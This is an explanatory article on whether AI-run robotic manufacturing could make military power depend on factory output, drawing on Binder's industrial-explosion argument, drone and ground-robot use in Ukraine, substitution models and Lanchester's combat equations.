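# Robotic manufacturing capacity as the basis of automated military power

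## What does it mean for military power to rest on factories?

Armed forces have always needed people to fight and industry to equip them. Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics might let industry largely replace those people. If AI can operate both weapons and the factories that make them, a state's military strength may come to depend on how many robots, drones and munitions it can build, and much less on how many soldiers it can recruit.

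Damon Binder makes the strongest version of this claim in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder, a physicist by training who works at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, and that factories make both robots and computer chips. A fixed workforce would then no longer limit production. Automated factories could build more automated factories and the machines to run them, and physical output would double about once a year. Binder calls this an industrial explosion, and he assumes no new technology other than AGI.

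A country with such an industry could make more shells, drones and other weapons than any rival without one. Its arms plants would employ nobody, and it would need fewer and fewer soldiers to use the weapons. A small population would no longer be a handicap, since many countries have enough raw materials for a very large industry once labour is no longer the limit. Binder adds that a two-year head start would mean four times the production.

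That last figure comes from compounding. If output doubles every T years, a lead of t years multiplies relative output by 2^(t/T), which gives four when T is one and t is two. With a doubling time of two years, closer to Binder's estimate for an economy that gives up fossil fuels, the same lead only doubles relative output. The calculation also assumes that both countries start at the same size and grow at the same rate. The small state in Binder's example outguns a populous one that has not automated. Between two automated states, size would matter again, measured by the starting stock of machines, land and minerals.

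Binder extends the argument to domestic politics. Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some influence over their rulers. A government that got its revenue and army from machines could ignore its people, as some governments funded by oil already do.

The claim is easier to test in four links:

1. Machines can replace soldiers, and the people who supply and support them.
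2. Industrial output, more than recruitment, sets how many machines a state can put in the field.
3. The side with more machines wins.
4. Some states can build far more than others, so the change shifts power between them.

Each step in the argument can fail even if the others hold. A state might build millions of drones and lack the crews to fly them, or have both and still lose to an enemy with better weapons. Binder argues at length for fast growth in output but gives only a few sentences to the replacement of soldiers and how output leads to victory.

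### Terms

Latent military power is the resources a state could turn into armed force, such as a car plant, as distinct from the forces it already has, such as a tank battalion. It includes the defence industrial base, which is the firms, plants, workers and suppliers that make a country's weapons. This base overlaps with civilian industry. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes an American builder of uncrewed boats that must compete with data centres for engines, because the same manufacturer's engines go into data-centre generators. States usually turn latent power into actual power through surge production, a rapid rise in weapons output after a crisis or war begins.

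Munitions are weapons consumed in use, such as shells, missiles, interceptors and one-way attack drones. A weapon is attritable if it is cheap enough that a force can lose many of them without being crippled. Most attritable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000, according to Steckler, while the Switchblade, an American one-way attack drone, costs roughly $100,000. Switchblades nonetheless made up most of what the Pentagon's Replicator programme delivered. The Pentagon had promised thousands of attritable systems by August 2025, but the programme had produced hundreds by then.

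An uncrewed system is a vehicle or weapon with nobody aboard, and it can be remote-controlled or autonomous. A remote-controlled system has a pilot elsewhere, connected by radio, satellite or a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the drone. An autonomous system, in Steckler's definition, navigates, makes decisions on board and carries out complex operations without human control. Many weapons fall in between, with a pilot picking the target and software steering the last stretch if the link drops. A fully automated force would go well beyond autonomous weapons, because machines would also launch, rearm, repair and supply them. Binder's argument depends on something close to this, and on transformative AI, meaning AI able to do most of the work people do, so that economies and armed forces no longer depend on human labour as they do now.

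### From mass armies to the arsenal of democracy

The belief that industry decides wars is much older than AI. When revolutionary France decreed mass conscription in 1793, it also assigned married men to forge arms and women to sew tents and uniforms, though the obvious measure of strength was still the number of men. Over the following century, railways and machine-made rifles made armies more dependent on industry. Daniels (2021), writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that the Industrial Revolution made new factors central to national power. In 1915, a shortage of artillery shells caused a political scandal in Britain and led the government to set up a Ministry of Munitions.

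In December 1940, Franklin Roosevelt gave the idea that military power rests on factories its best-known phrase when he called on the United States to become "the great arsenal of democracy". The country was not yet at war, and its factories were to arm Britain before any American army fought. This was about as close as the period came to separating industrial power from soldiers, but by 1945 the United States had about 12 million people in uniform.

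Planners then tried to measure industrial potential. In the 1930s, the economist Wassily Leontief had developed input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Binder recounts that in 1945 Leontief used them to project American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points, and that military planners adopted the method to study how fast industry could remobilize for a war with the Soviet Union. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's longer technical treatment, applies the same kind of table to an economy without workers.

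*Engines of power*, by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, finds that electricity raised industrial productivity and with it the potential to produce arms, but took many decades to spread through the branches of armed forces. The armed forces that gained most could draw on a strong civilian base of electrical skill and industry. A paper from OpenAI argues more broadly that long-run shifts in economic strength have often moved the balance of power more than particular weapons have. In these historical cases factories made soldiers more effective, whereas the AI version of the idea proposes that factories could replace soldiers.

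### Who holds the AI version

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized an early version of this idea in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that rapidly multiplying robot factories would let the leader in AI dominate through sheer quantity of materiel, with millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. But he put more weight on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, which he expected to compress a century of military invention into less than a decade. His model was the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army. The American-led coalition, with roughly equal or smaller numbers, destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks while losing 31 of its own. This is evidence for the value of a technological lead and against the idea that the side with more machines wins.

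Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make a more limited case in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They write that a state's influence used to rest on its wealth and population, and that AI changes this by turning capital into labour. Their preferred measure of economic power would then be the number of advanced AI chips a country has. They warn that existing industrial capacity may limit how fast a state can build even what a superintelligence designs, and that many states depend on Chinese parts for drones and robots. They also expect that any state that wants to defend itself will find it nearly unavoidable to mass-produce both. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has a commercial interest in the subject because his companies make drones that Ukraine uses.

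Andreas Urbanski, who has worked on AI at Google and on military hardware at Airbus, makes an argument that does not depend on superintelligence. Urbanski's *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence* (2026), a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, redefines military power as the capacity to combine AI with robotics and build the result at scale. It compares the consumption of uncrewed systems on today's battlefields to that of shells in the First World War, and names China as the country best placed to supply them. Urbanski also argues that a shortage of people gives governments a reason to want such forces, whatever their military merits. China's workforce will shrink by at least a quarter by 2050, Russia has taken some 1.4 million dead and wounded in Ukraine, and Germany can barely find volunteers for an army of 260,000.

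Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, expects AI to change what determines military power and thinks much will depend on whether the United States and Europe can reverse their industrial decline. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* considers the extreme case, in which one country outgrows the rest of the world combined and so gains military dominance. Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that once intelligence is abundant, countries will run short of production lines, laboratories and test ranges instead.

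Urbanski's scenario could come true with AI only modestly better than today's, but Binder's requires machines that can do nearly everything a factory worker or a soldier does.

The main doubts are these:

- Someone who shared Moorhouse (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible but say very little about how likely it is.
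- Armed forces may adopt the machines slowly, since Steckler counts eight kinds of barrier, from technical faults to military culture, and expects even a total war to remove only most of them.
- Firepower may not bring victory: the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its war with Iran, using AI to speed up targeting, and in Steckler's judgement gained no strategic success from it.
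- A country may have the factories and lack the inputs, as with the permanent magnets in drone motors, of which RUSI puts China's share at 90 to 98 percent.
- Nuclear weapons may cap what any number of drones can achieve, although Aschenbrenner thinks a sufficient lead in AI would overcome even those.

### Where robots stand in late 2026

Ukraine is the closest test so far of whether military power rests on factories, and machines already do most of the killing there. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said drones made over 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). In November, *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reported that Ukraine had set aside around 30 billion euros to buy 9 million drones in 2026. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a front line that machines increasingly hold because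 Ukraine is short of men.

Fedorov's figure covers who delivers the strike, but not how many people that takes. Steckler wrote in August 2026 that every uncrewed system in the war still needed at least one human pilot, and often a crew. The military analyst Paul Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that the drones are mostly remote-controlled and do not cooperate with one another as a swarm would. Remote control also leaves a force dependent on its communications. When new speed restrictions took effect on Starshield, a satellite service that some Ukrainian drones rely on, every mission using it reportedly failed after three days, according to Kryzhanivska.

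Steckler's blanket statement now looks too strong. Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use an autonomous guidance system, and Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* of 5 December 2026 adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator. These designs use widely sold parts, including a single-board computer whose Chinese version costs about $100. It is unclear how many of these weapons Russia has or how often they choose the right target. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports a warning from Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, that AI may be taking the lead in combat decisions by 2027. Most drones still have pilots, but that could change quickly.

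Ground robots mainly carry things. Ukrainian ground robots completed a record 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, and *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the vast majority were simple supply runs. In one brigade examined in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026), about 95 percent of robot tasks are logistics or evacuation and 2 percent are combat. Bidochko concludes that the fleet takes over labour more than it adds killing power. This still bears on Binder's argument, because carrying and evacuating are also soldiers' work. *Україна хоче замінити третину піхоти роботами* (ForUA, 2026), drawing on Forbes, reports that robots could eventually take over up to a third of infantry tasks at the front.

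There is less evidence about attacks by robots alone. Ukraine recently sent 28 armed ground robots, with no soldiers, to attack Russian lines, and Russian drones defeated them. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, thinks the loss will matter little because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands and the next group might get through. This is still a prediction, and it applies the idea that military power rests on factories to a single assault.

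Factories have changed less than the front. Ukraine and Russia expanded drone production with cheap Chinese components and cheap human labour, as Steckler shows. One Ukrainian manufacturer pays its average worker $500 a month, about a tenth of what a comparable American earns, and Russia has coerced young African women into assembling drones. Lavelle judges that general-purpose robots are still clumsy at many of the tasks involved in making high-grade military hardware, and Urbanski cites a Stanford count in which AI robots fail nine out of ten everyday tasks. Binder replies that automation has been held back by robots' inability to see and think, not by their hardware. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, but engineers had to program every motion in advance, which was expensive. Robots under AI control can now fold laundry and assemble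 cardboard boxes, though these tasks are much simpler than building a missile.

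## How far can machines replace soldiers, and which work stays with people?

Armies began replacing soldiers with equipment long before AI. The share of Europeans under arms rose for about nine hundred years, peaked in the early twentieth century and has fallen since. In one economic model, growing income accounts for both the rise and the fall. Poor countries needed most of their people to farm, so early growth freed men for war. Later growth made equipment cheap relative to soldiers, so governments bought more of it and kept fewer people in uniform. If income keeps rising in the model, the share of people in the army falls towards zero, while military spending settles at a steady share of the economy.

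### Soldiers and arms as substitutes

That prediction depends on the elasticity of substitution between soldiers and arms, which measures how readily a military can swap one for the other. If the elasticity is 1.2 and soldiers become 10 percent more expensive relative to arms, a government that wants the most power for its money will use about 12 percent more arms per soldier. Estimates from records of up to 146 countries between 1816 and 2007 range from 1.15 to 1.24.

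The model combines the two inputs in a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

X = [αN^((ε−1)/ε) + (1−α)G^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

Here X is military power, N is the number of soldiers, G is the quantity of arms, α is the weight on soldiers and ε is the elasticity.

With an elasticity of 1.2, equal weights, and units in which soldiers, arms and power all start at one, the inner exponents are 1/6 and the outer exponent is 6. Ten times the arms with the same soldiers gives (0.5 + 0.5 × 10^(1/6))^6, or about 3.5 times the power. With no soldiers, the soldiers' term disappears and power is G × 0.5^6, or G/64, where G is the quantity of arms. The force then needs 64 times its original arms to match its original power. If arms output doubled every year, as in Binder's scenario, it would take six years to grow that much.

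If the elasticity is instead below one, arms cannot fully replace soldiers. At 0.8, the exponents turn negative, and power falls to zero as the soldiers disappear, however many arms the state has. Even with the original number of soldiers, an unlimited supply of arms gives only 16 times the original power.

The figure of 64 is an illustration and would be a poor forecast, because small changes in the elasticity change it greatly. At an elasticity of 1.24, the force without soldiers needs about 36 times the arms, and at 1.15 about 200 times. No army in the data came close to having no soldiers, so the calculation applies the formula far outside the range of the data. The records also leave out contractors, so some of the apparent fall in military labour may be work that moved from soldiers to contractors.

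AI could change the elasticity. Nearly every weapon between 1816 and 2007 needed a crew, so an extra tank was of little use without people to drive it. A weapon that finds its own target, and a robot that reloads it, would make arms less dependent on soldiers. At an elasticity of 2, a force without soldiers would need only four times the arms to match one with them. But the formula treats soldiers as a single input, although they do many different jobs. Even if machines could do nine of every ten jobs, the number of people an army needs could still depend on the tenth.

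### Piloting, repair and arming

Uncrewed systems have so far moved many soldiers into new jobs. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, according to Steckler, and about 80,000 of its service members take part in drone operations in some way (Kyiv Post, *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many 'Ace' Drone Pilots From?*). The commander of Ukraine's drone forces estimates that Russia's drone forces grew from 86,000 people at the start of 2026 to 114,000 by May (Kyiv Independent, *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says*, 2026). Russia aims to have 1.5 million trained operators by 2030, according to a London School of Economics paper on drone training (LSE, 2026).

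Most units need at least about one operator per drone. A second RUSI commentary, on attritable platforms, finds that several people usually run each system, and that older, larger drones can need 150 to 200. Software is starting to reduce the number of people needed. Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian bomber-drone unit, assigns up to five aircraft to one pilot, according to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*. The unit's targets can be 35 to 60 kilometres away, more than 25 minutes' flight each way. Software flies the route, and the pilot connects for a few minutes to line up each strike.

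Removing the pilot altogether makes a drone more expensive. Andrii Chulyk, who runs the Ukrainian drone-technology company Sine Engineering, told Euromaidan Press that a drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000. A piloted night drone that can lock on to a target costs about $700. The company argues that one automated drone could replace up to ten simpler ones on hard missions, though it has a commercial interest in saying so.

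Automating the last stretch of a drone's flight is already cheap. Steckler cites guidance modules that cost $300 per drone, and an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Choosing the target is harder, because the drone has to tell a working vehicle from a wreck or a decoy using a computer small enough to carry. The best object-detection models perform about 30 percent worse on such hardware than in the laboratory. The Russian designs that can already attack without an operator suggest that this problem is becoming easier to solve.

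People do almost all of the work between missions. *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, describes a workshop near the front in north-eastern Ukraine where mechanics prepare wheeled robots that carry 20 kilograms of explosives and fit others with experimental equipment such as rocket racks. The mechanics belong to NC13, a unit that uses ground robots for attacks. Steckler adds that it takes hours of engineering to make new AI software work with the many types of drone in Ukraine, and that launch catapults break after about twenty uses. At sea, an uncrewed boat has nobody aboard to clear a dead gull out of an engine intake.

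Layton (2018), in *Our New Model Robot Armies*, reported a forecast that a battlegroup in 2030 might have 250 to 300 soldiers and several thousand robots, compared with about 1,200 soldiers at the time. Layton also warned that such an army would need many skilled technicians to maintain the robots. So far, the warning has proved more accurate than the forecast. Repair is hard to automate because every damaged machine is different, and robots still handle unfamiliar objects badly. Cheap drones that explode when used don't need repair afterward, but people still have to fit their batteries and warheads.

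### Supply

Robots have made the most progress in carrying things to and from the front. Farrell explains that Russian drones have made the area near the line too dangerous for ordinary vehicles, so almost every Ukrainian brigade now has a ground-robot unit. *Robots at work* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports about 112,000 supply and evacuation missions between January and early September. In November a battalion commander said robots handled about 80 percent of frontline logistics in the Third Army Corps, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026).

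These percentages cover only the stretch nearest the enemy, not the depots and trucks behind it. The work also takes up operators' time. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that one unit's robot made 18 trips in a month and was moving for 88.5 hours, or almost five hours a trip. A person was presumably at the controls for much of that time. Rough ground can stop the robots, and drones target them.

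Losing robots can force soldiers back into work the robots had taken over. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, reports a Ukrainian claim that Russia has had to send troops and armoured vehicles on supply runs again because it lost so many robots. The size of the loss is uncertain, since a separate count by Ukraine's General Staff lists only 3,213 robots lost since 2022. If the claim is right, the number of soldiers a supply line needs depends directly on how fast factories can replace its robots.

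### Holding and governing territory

Robots have occasionally held ground. In *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* (Tucha, 2026), the unit's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, says NC13 held a position for 45 days in 2025 with one robot armed with a machine gun. He also says two explosive robots can destroy a dugout, a task that would otherwise take up to eight soldiers. The unit says its robots have saved 6,000 lives, but that is the number of soldiers it did not have to send, many of whom would have survived.

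Fighting at close quarters is much harder to automate. Reuters found that ground robots cannot clear a building or a trench as an infantry team can. Ukrainska Pravda (2026) reports that frontline troops most want a replacement for the rifleman in the trench, and that this is now the hardest problem Ukrainian engineers are working on. Tencore, which has delivered more than 4,000 ground robots to Ukraine's forces, said in July that only "a very small number" of its machines are used in combat (Rozouvan, 2026).

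The recent attack by 28 robots shows how units are trying to close the gap. Eighteen carried anti-tank launchers, two carried grenade launchers and eight were explosive, according to Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. These details and the report that the attack failed come from Russian Telegram channels. Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, wants robots to replace about a third of its frontline troops by the end of 2026, and thinks the figure could eventually reach 80 percent. The corps still relies on troops to retake land.

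Governing a captured town involves other tasks, such as searching houses, settling disputes, finding informers and keeping the water running. At least two Russian soldiers have surrendered to NC13's robots, so a machine can sometimes make a person obey, but controlling a hostile city would be much harder than getting a frightened soldier in a trench to surrender. Transformative AI could probably do an occupation's paperwork and watch the streets more closely than any garrison, but nobody has tested whether a population would submit to it.

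### Intelligence, command and permission to fire

AI has advanced furthest in analysis, which doesn't require a robot. An American intelligence official cited by Steckler said that computer vision raised the number of targets the United States could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, raised it to 5,000. American forces struck only about 340 targets a day early in the war with Iran, so analysis probably no longer limited the number of strikes.

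Finding targets at a high rate does not guarantee that they are real. American marines once fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees, and both armies in Ukraine put out inflatable and plywood decoys. Poor records are another obstacle. In 2024 the manager of a US Army AI project described the army's data as scattered and unlabelled.

Officers still decide which missions take priority, who may use which part of the sky and which radio frequencies each unit gets. Computers could do much of this faster, and crowding at the front in Ukraine already causes friendly fire and radio interference. The main obstacle to handing over this work is distrust. During fighting with Yemen's Houthi movement in 2024, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat. Steckler blames a lack of training and doctrine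 (official guidance on how to fight), which better software alone would not provide.

Permission to use force is partly a legal and political matter. Pilots recall waiting about five minutes for clearance to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Steckler attributes such differences to how restrictive the rules were. American policy requires that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons, but does not define "appropriate". The Pentagon was due to update the policy by September 2026. The United States has no rules of engagement written for autonomous weapons, so it is unclear whether an uncrewed machine is ever allowed to fire in self-defence.

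Pilots, armourers and mechanics are a bigger problem for Binder's argument than the requirement for human approval, because today an army needs more of them whenever it gets more machines. Approval need not take many people. A small staff could authorize an attack by a million drones if it approved the attack as a whole and not each shot. A government could also drop the approval requirement overnight, but it can't create robots that repair other robots by decree.

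### A simulated Korean war

*The Impact of Automation on Combat Effectiveness*, from The Defence Horizon Journal, looks for the best mix of people and machines for South Korea in a war with North Korea. Its simulation adapts predator-prey equations from ecology. Each army has machines, combat soldiers and maintenance staff. Machines can destroy both people and other machines, but combat soldiers can only kill people. Maintenance staff do not fight, but they repair damaged machines, which cannot otherwise return to battle.

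In the simulation, neither side receives reinforcements or new weapons, and the two fight without pause until one has nothing left. North Korea starts every run with 50 machines, 100 combat soldiers and 30 maintainers.

| South Korea's machines | Combat soldiers | Maintainers | Winner | Engagements until the war ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 30 | South | about 175 |
| 100 | 50 | 30 | South | about 25 |
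| 50 | 100 | 50 | North | more than 175 |
| 100 | 100 | 30 | South | about 15 |

The study concludes that combining machines with a stronger human force works better than replacing soldiers, because the combined army's war took about 15 engagements instead of 25. But the combined army had the same 100 machines plus 50 extra soldiers, so it was simply bigger. A fair comparison would give both armies the same budget.

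The South's defeat is also odd, because it had as many machines and combat soldiers as the North and 20 more maintainers. The study attributes the defeat to the cost of sustaining people, but it may just be a quirk of the equations. There was no battlefield data for setting the rates of killing and repair, and soldiers in Ukraine regularly destroy robots.

The ban on new weapons is the most serious limitation for studying industrial power, because a state that could build machines quickly during the war would gain nothing from doing so under it. Ukrainian practice is better evidence for combining machines with soldiers, since the Third Army Corps uses robots alongside aerial drones and infantry, and each does things the others cannot.

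### Fewer recruits

Urbanski's argument that a lack of recruits pushes governments towards machines also applies to South Korea, which had about 500,000 active troops in 2022 against North Korea's 1.28 million. The South relies on conscripting men in their twenties, and its birth rate has fallen well below one child per woman. In a RUSI commentary, Urbanski expects China to have 250 million fewer people by 2050 and notes that Russia's population was already declining before its losses in Ukraine. Germany has passed a law preparing for a possible return to conscription. Layton expected robots to help countries short of recruits, and thought that small rich states might field more combat mass than large poor ones.

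China has less need to replace soldiers than Russia, Germany and South Korea do, because in 2050 it will still have several times as many people as those three countries combined. A shortage of recruits gives a country a reason to use robots, but it doesn't help make them work. Robot forces need mechanics and engineers, who come from the same shrinking generations and whom civilian employers also want.

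An essay from the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford, argues that manpower will stay central to war because controlling land takes people, even when weapons can destroy the enemy. It also argues that software is unlikely to match the judgement of experienced soldiers, and that victory depends on a nation's will, which machines cannot supply. Frontline states are considering conscription again even as drones spread.

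The strongest argument that machines can't replace soldiers concerns fighting on land, because robots still do badly in trenches and buildings. This matters less to a defender that only has to stop an advance, or to a navy enforcing a blockade. Doubts about machines' judgement rest partly on the use of human pilots for small attack drones in Ukraine, but some of those drones no longer have pilots. Renewed interest in conscription shows what governments trust today, but it is weak evidence of what they would choose if they had transformative AI. A government that could fight without conscripts might also need less national will.

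## Does the side that can build more win?

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a mathematical version of the idea that larger numbers bring victory. Analysts now apply it to drones.

### Lanchester's equations

Suppose a red force of R units fights a green force of G units. Each red unit destroys r green units an hour, and each green unit destroys g red units an hour. If every unit can see and shoot at the enemy, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting:

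dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −rR

Dividing the first equation by the second gives dR/dG = gG/(rR), or rR dR = gG dG. Integrating both sides gives:

rR² − gG² = constant

This quantity stays the same throughout the battle. If it starts above zero, red's numbers can never fall to zero, so red wins. A side's strength is therefore the effectiveness of its units multiplied by the square of their number. Analysts call this the square law. The number is squared because each extra unit both adds to its own side's fire and gives the enemy another target.

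If 300 red units fight 100 green ones, red's strength is 90,000r and green's is 10,000g, where r and g are the effectiveness of a single red or green unit. Green's units must therefore be nine times as effective as red's to draw, and more than nine times to win.

*Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) describes two situations in which a larger force gains less from its numbers. In hand-to-hand fighting, most of the larger force has to wait behind the front rank. When gunners fire blindly into an area, they hit more enemies if more are there, so a larger force loses more. With blind fire, each side's losses depend on the product of the two force sizes, R and G. Dividing one side's loss equation by the other's cancels that product, so ρR − γG stays constant during the battle, where ρ and γ are each side's effectiveness, adjusted for how far the enemy has spread out. Under this linear law,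 a force outnumbered three to one needs units only three times as effective to match its enemy.

Reusable robot fighters that shoot at each other roughly fit Lanchester's model of aimed fire. One-way attack drones don't, because each can strike only once. If half of them hit, 1,000 drones strike 500 targets and 2,000 strike 1,000. Extra drones help more against a defence with a fixed capacity. If it can shoot down 80 a night, a raid of 100 gets 20 through and a raid of 200 gets 120 through.

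Good tactics can cancel the advantage of numbers. In one of MacKay's examples, 200 red units fight 100 green units that are each three times as effective. If all of them fight at once, red wins with 100 units left. If green can fight the reds in two groups of 100, one after the other, green wins with about 58 left.

Lanchester's equations fit real battles badly. Analysts have tried them on Iwo Jima, the Ardennes and Kursk, and MacKay reports that the best-fitting exponents vary enormously. An analysis of a range of battles found exponents that give force size even less weight than the linear law does, so a force outnumbered three to one would need to be only about 2.2 times as effective to match its opponent. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) notes that the equations always produce the same winner from the same start, while real battles are often unpredictable.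 The equations are useful for working out the implications of a way of fighting, but poor for forecasting.

### Quantity against quality

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, examines whether AI will favour large numbers of weapons over better ones. It uses the example of the Me 262, a German jet fighter of 1945 that was roughly nine times as lethal as the American propeller-driven P-51D. By the square law, three times as many P-51s would have cancelled that advantage. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the RAND team thinks nine to one is probably about the largest advantage in quality anyone could have against a sophisticated opponent.

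In a modern version, 300 autonomous fighters with the same nine-to-one advantage face 950 cheaper drones. Under the square law, the drones would win with about 300 left. They would lose about 650 aircraft, which an air force with a pilot in every cockpit could hardly accept.

AI could also make the larger force cost less than the smaller one. A robotic fighter needs no trained pilot, ejection seat or life support, and an air force can store it for years like a missile. A drone similar to the experimental American XQ-58 Valkyrie would cost an estimated 4.7 times less than a crewed Chinese J-20, so 950 drones would cost about as much as 202 J-20s.

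A J-20 costs as much as 4.7 drones. To justify its price, it must be 4.7 times as effective as a single drone under the linear law, or about 22 times as effective (4.7 squared) under the square law.

Burdette presents the findings as preliminary, and another part of the study weakens the case for quantity. The RAND team expects AI to help forces hide as well as search, by running swarms of decoys, faking radio traffic and moving troops when no satellite is overhead. Combining reports from many sensors is also NP-hard, which means that no known method is sure to solve large cases quickly. The square law assumes that forces can aim at their targets. If good hiding makes the enemy fire blindly, a force's strength grows only in proportion to its numbers, not to their square. But decoys also have to be manufactured, so a large producer could also hide better.

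Greater numbers can't always make up for weak weapons. In simulations of two fighting swarms, *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) found that when the defenders' weapons fell below a critical range, the attacking swarm was as dangerous as one 10 to 100 times its size. The result applies only to the simulated scenario, but it shows how saving a little money on each drone's weapons could make a whole fleet ineffective.

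Montgomery, Sharp and Hacker (2024), in *Quality Has a Quality All Its Own*, defend expensive weapons because they cause "virtual attrition". An enemy that fears a superior weapon keeps its forces farther back and spends more on protecting them, so it is weaker even if the weapon destroys nothing. Lanchester's equations omit this effect because they include only destroyed units. The case for cheap drones doesn't always favour the larger power. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, think large quantities of drones could help the United States defeat a major power with bigger forces, if the Pentagon changed its training, doctrine and culture.

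### Cheap drones and costly interceptors

The Shahed, an Iranian one-way attack drone with a motorcycle-type engine, costs between $20,000 and $50,000 to build. American forces sometimes shoot one down with a missile worth more than $1 million, a cost difference that Fortune (2026) calls a problem. A Patriot interceptor costs more than $3 million, according to Just Security, which is enough to build 60 to 150 Shaheds. Phenomenal World (2026) questions how analysts estimate the Shahed's price, but even if it were three times as high, the gap would still be very wide.

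An interceptor can be worth firing even when it costs far more than its target. CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* discusses the US Navy's use of $2 million missiles against $2,000 Houthi drones and warns that the comparison can mislead. If the drone threatens a $2 billion warship, firing the missile is justified even if it lowers the chance of losing the ship by only a tenth of a percentage point. A commentary from the Modern War Institute adds that long-range interceptors also keep enemy bombers away from American bases, a benefit that is left out when only downed drones are counted.

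Production is often a tighter limit than money. The United States outspent Iran more than 100 to 1 in 2024, so it could afford for some time to use interceptors that cost more than the weapons they stopped. But Lockheed Martin built only about 600 of the most advanced Patriot interceptors in 2025, and Ukraine used about 700 in four months of the following winter. Cheaper defences can save the scarce missiles for targets that nothing else can stop. According to Hvylya's report on a RUSI analysis of the first 16 days of the Iran war, coalition guns fired about 509,500 rounds for $25 million, while interceptor missiles cost at least $19 billion. Guns have a short range and many of the missiles had harder targets, so these totals don't show that guns are more efficient.

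Ukraine has gone furthest in making the defence cheap. *These are Ukraine’s $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the United States and its allies asked Ukraine for help after using billions of dollars' worth of missiles in three days. A better-known interceptor drone, the Sting, costs about $2,500. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council says the country built 100,000 interceptor drones in a year and that over 60 percent of their missions succeed. If success means a destroyed target, shooting down a Shahed takes about $4,200 worth of Stings, between a twelfth and a fifth of what the Shahed costs the attacker. This estimate excludes the cost of crews and guidance radars.

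Estimates of how much interceptor drones contribute vary widely. DroneXL (2026), citing The Economist, reports that they made 70 percent of Ukraine's record 1,704 Shahed kills in January 2026. C-UAS Hub's *Ukrainian interceptor drones now down 30% of Russian air targets* cites a Ukrainian air force colonel for the 30 percent figure, which covers all air targets, not just Shaheds. In Ukrinform's *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four months*, Fedorov, then defence minister, said the drones' share of Shahed kills had doubled in four months. Stopping massed attacks also depends on good networks. FPRI (2025), a Philadelphia think tank, concludes from the American defence of Israel that standard equipment and shared data matter more than the price of each shot.

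In this contest, the advantage has gone to whichever side found a cheaper weapon that could do the job and then built it in quantity. This only partly supports the manufacturing view, because Ukraine built the cheap interceptors even though American industry is far larger than its own.

### Measuring whole states

To compare what countries could put into a war, political scientists most often use the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). It comes from the Correlates of War project, an academic database of wars since 1816. The index has six components:

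- total population
- urban population
- iron and steel production
- energy consumption
- military personnel
- military spending

A state's score is the average of its shares of the world total in six components. A country with 30 percent of the world's steel and 10 percent of each of the other five would score about 13 percent. Three of the components count people, so if machines replaced most soldiers and workers, half the index would measure something that no longer mattered much.

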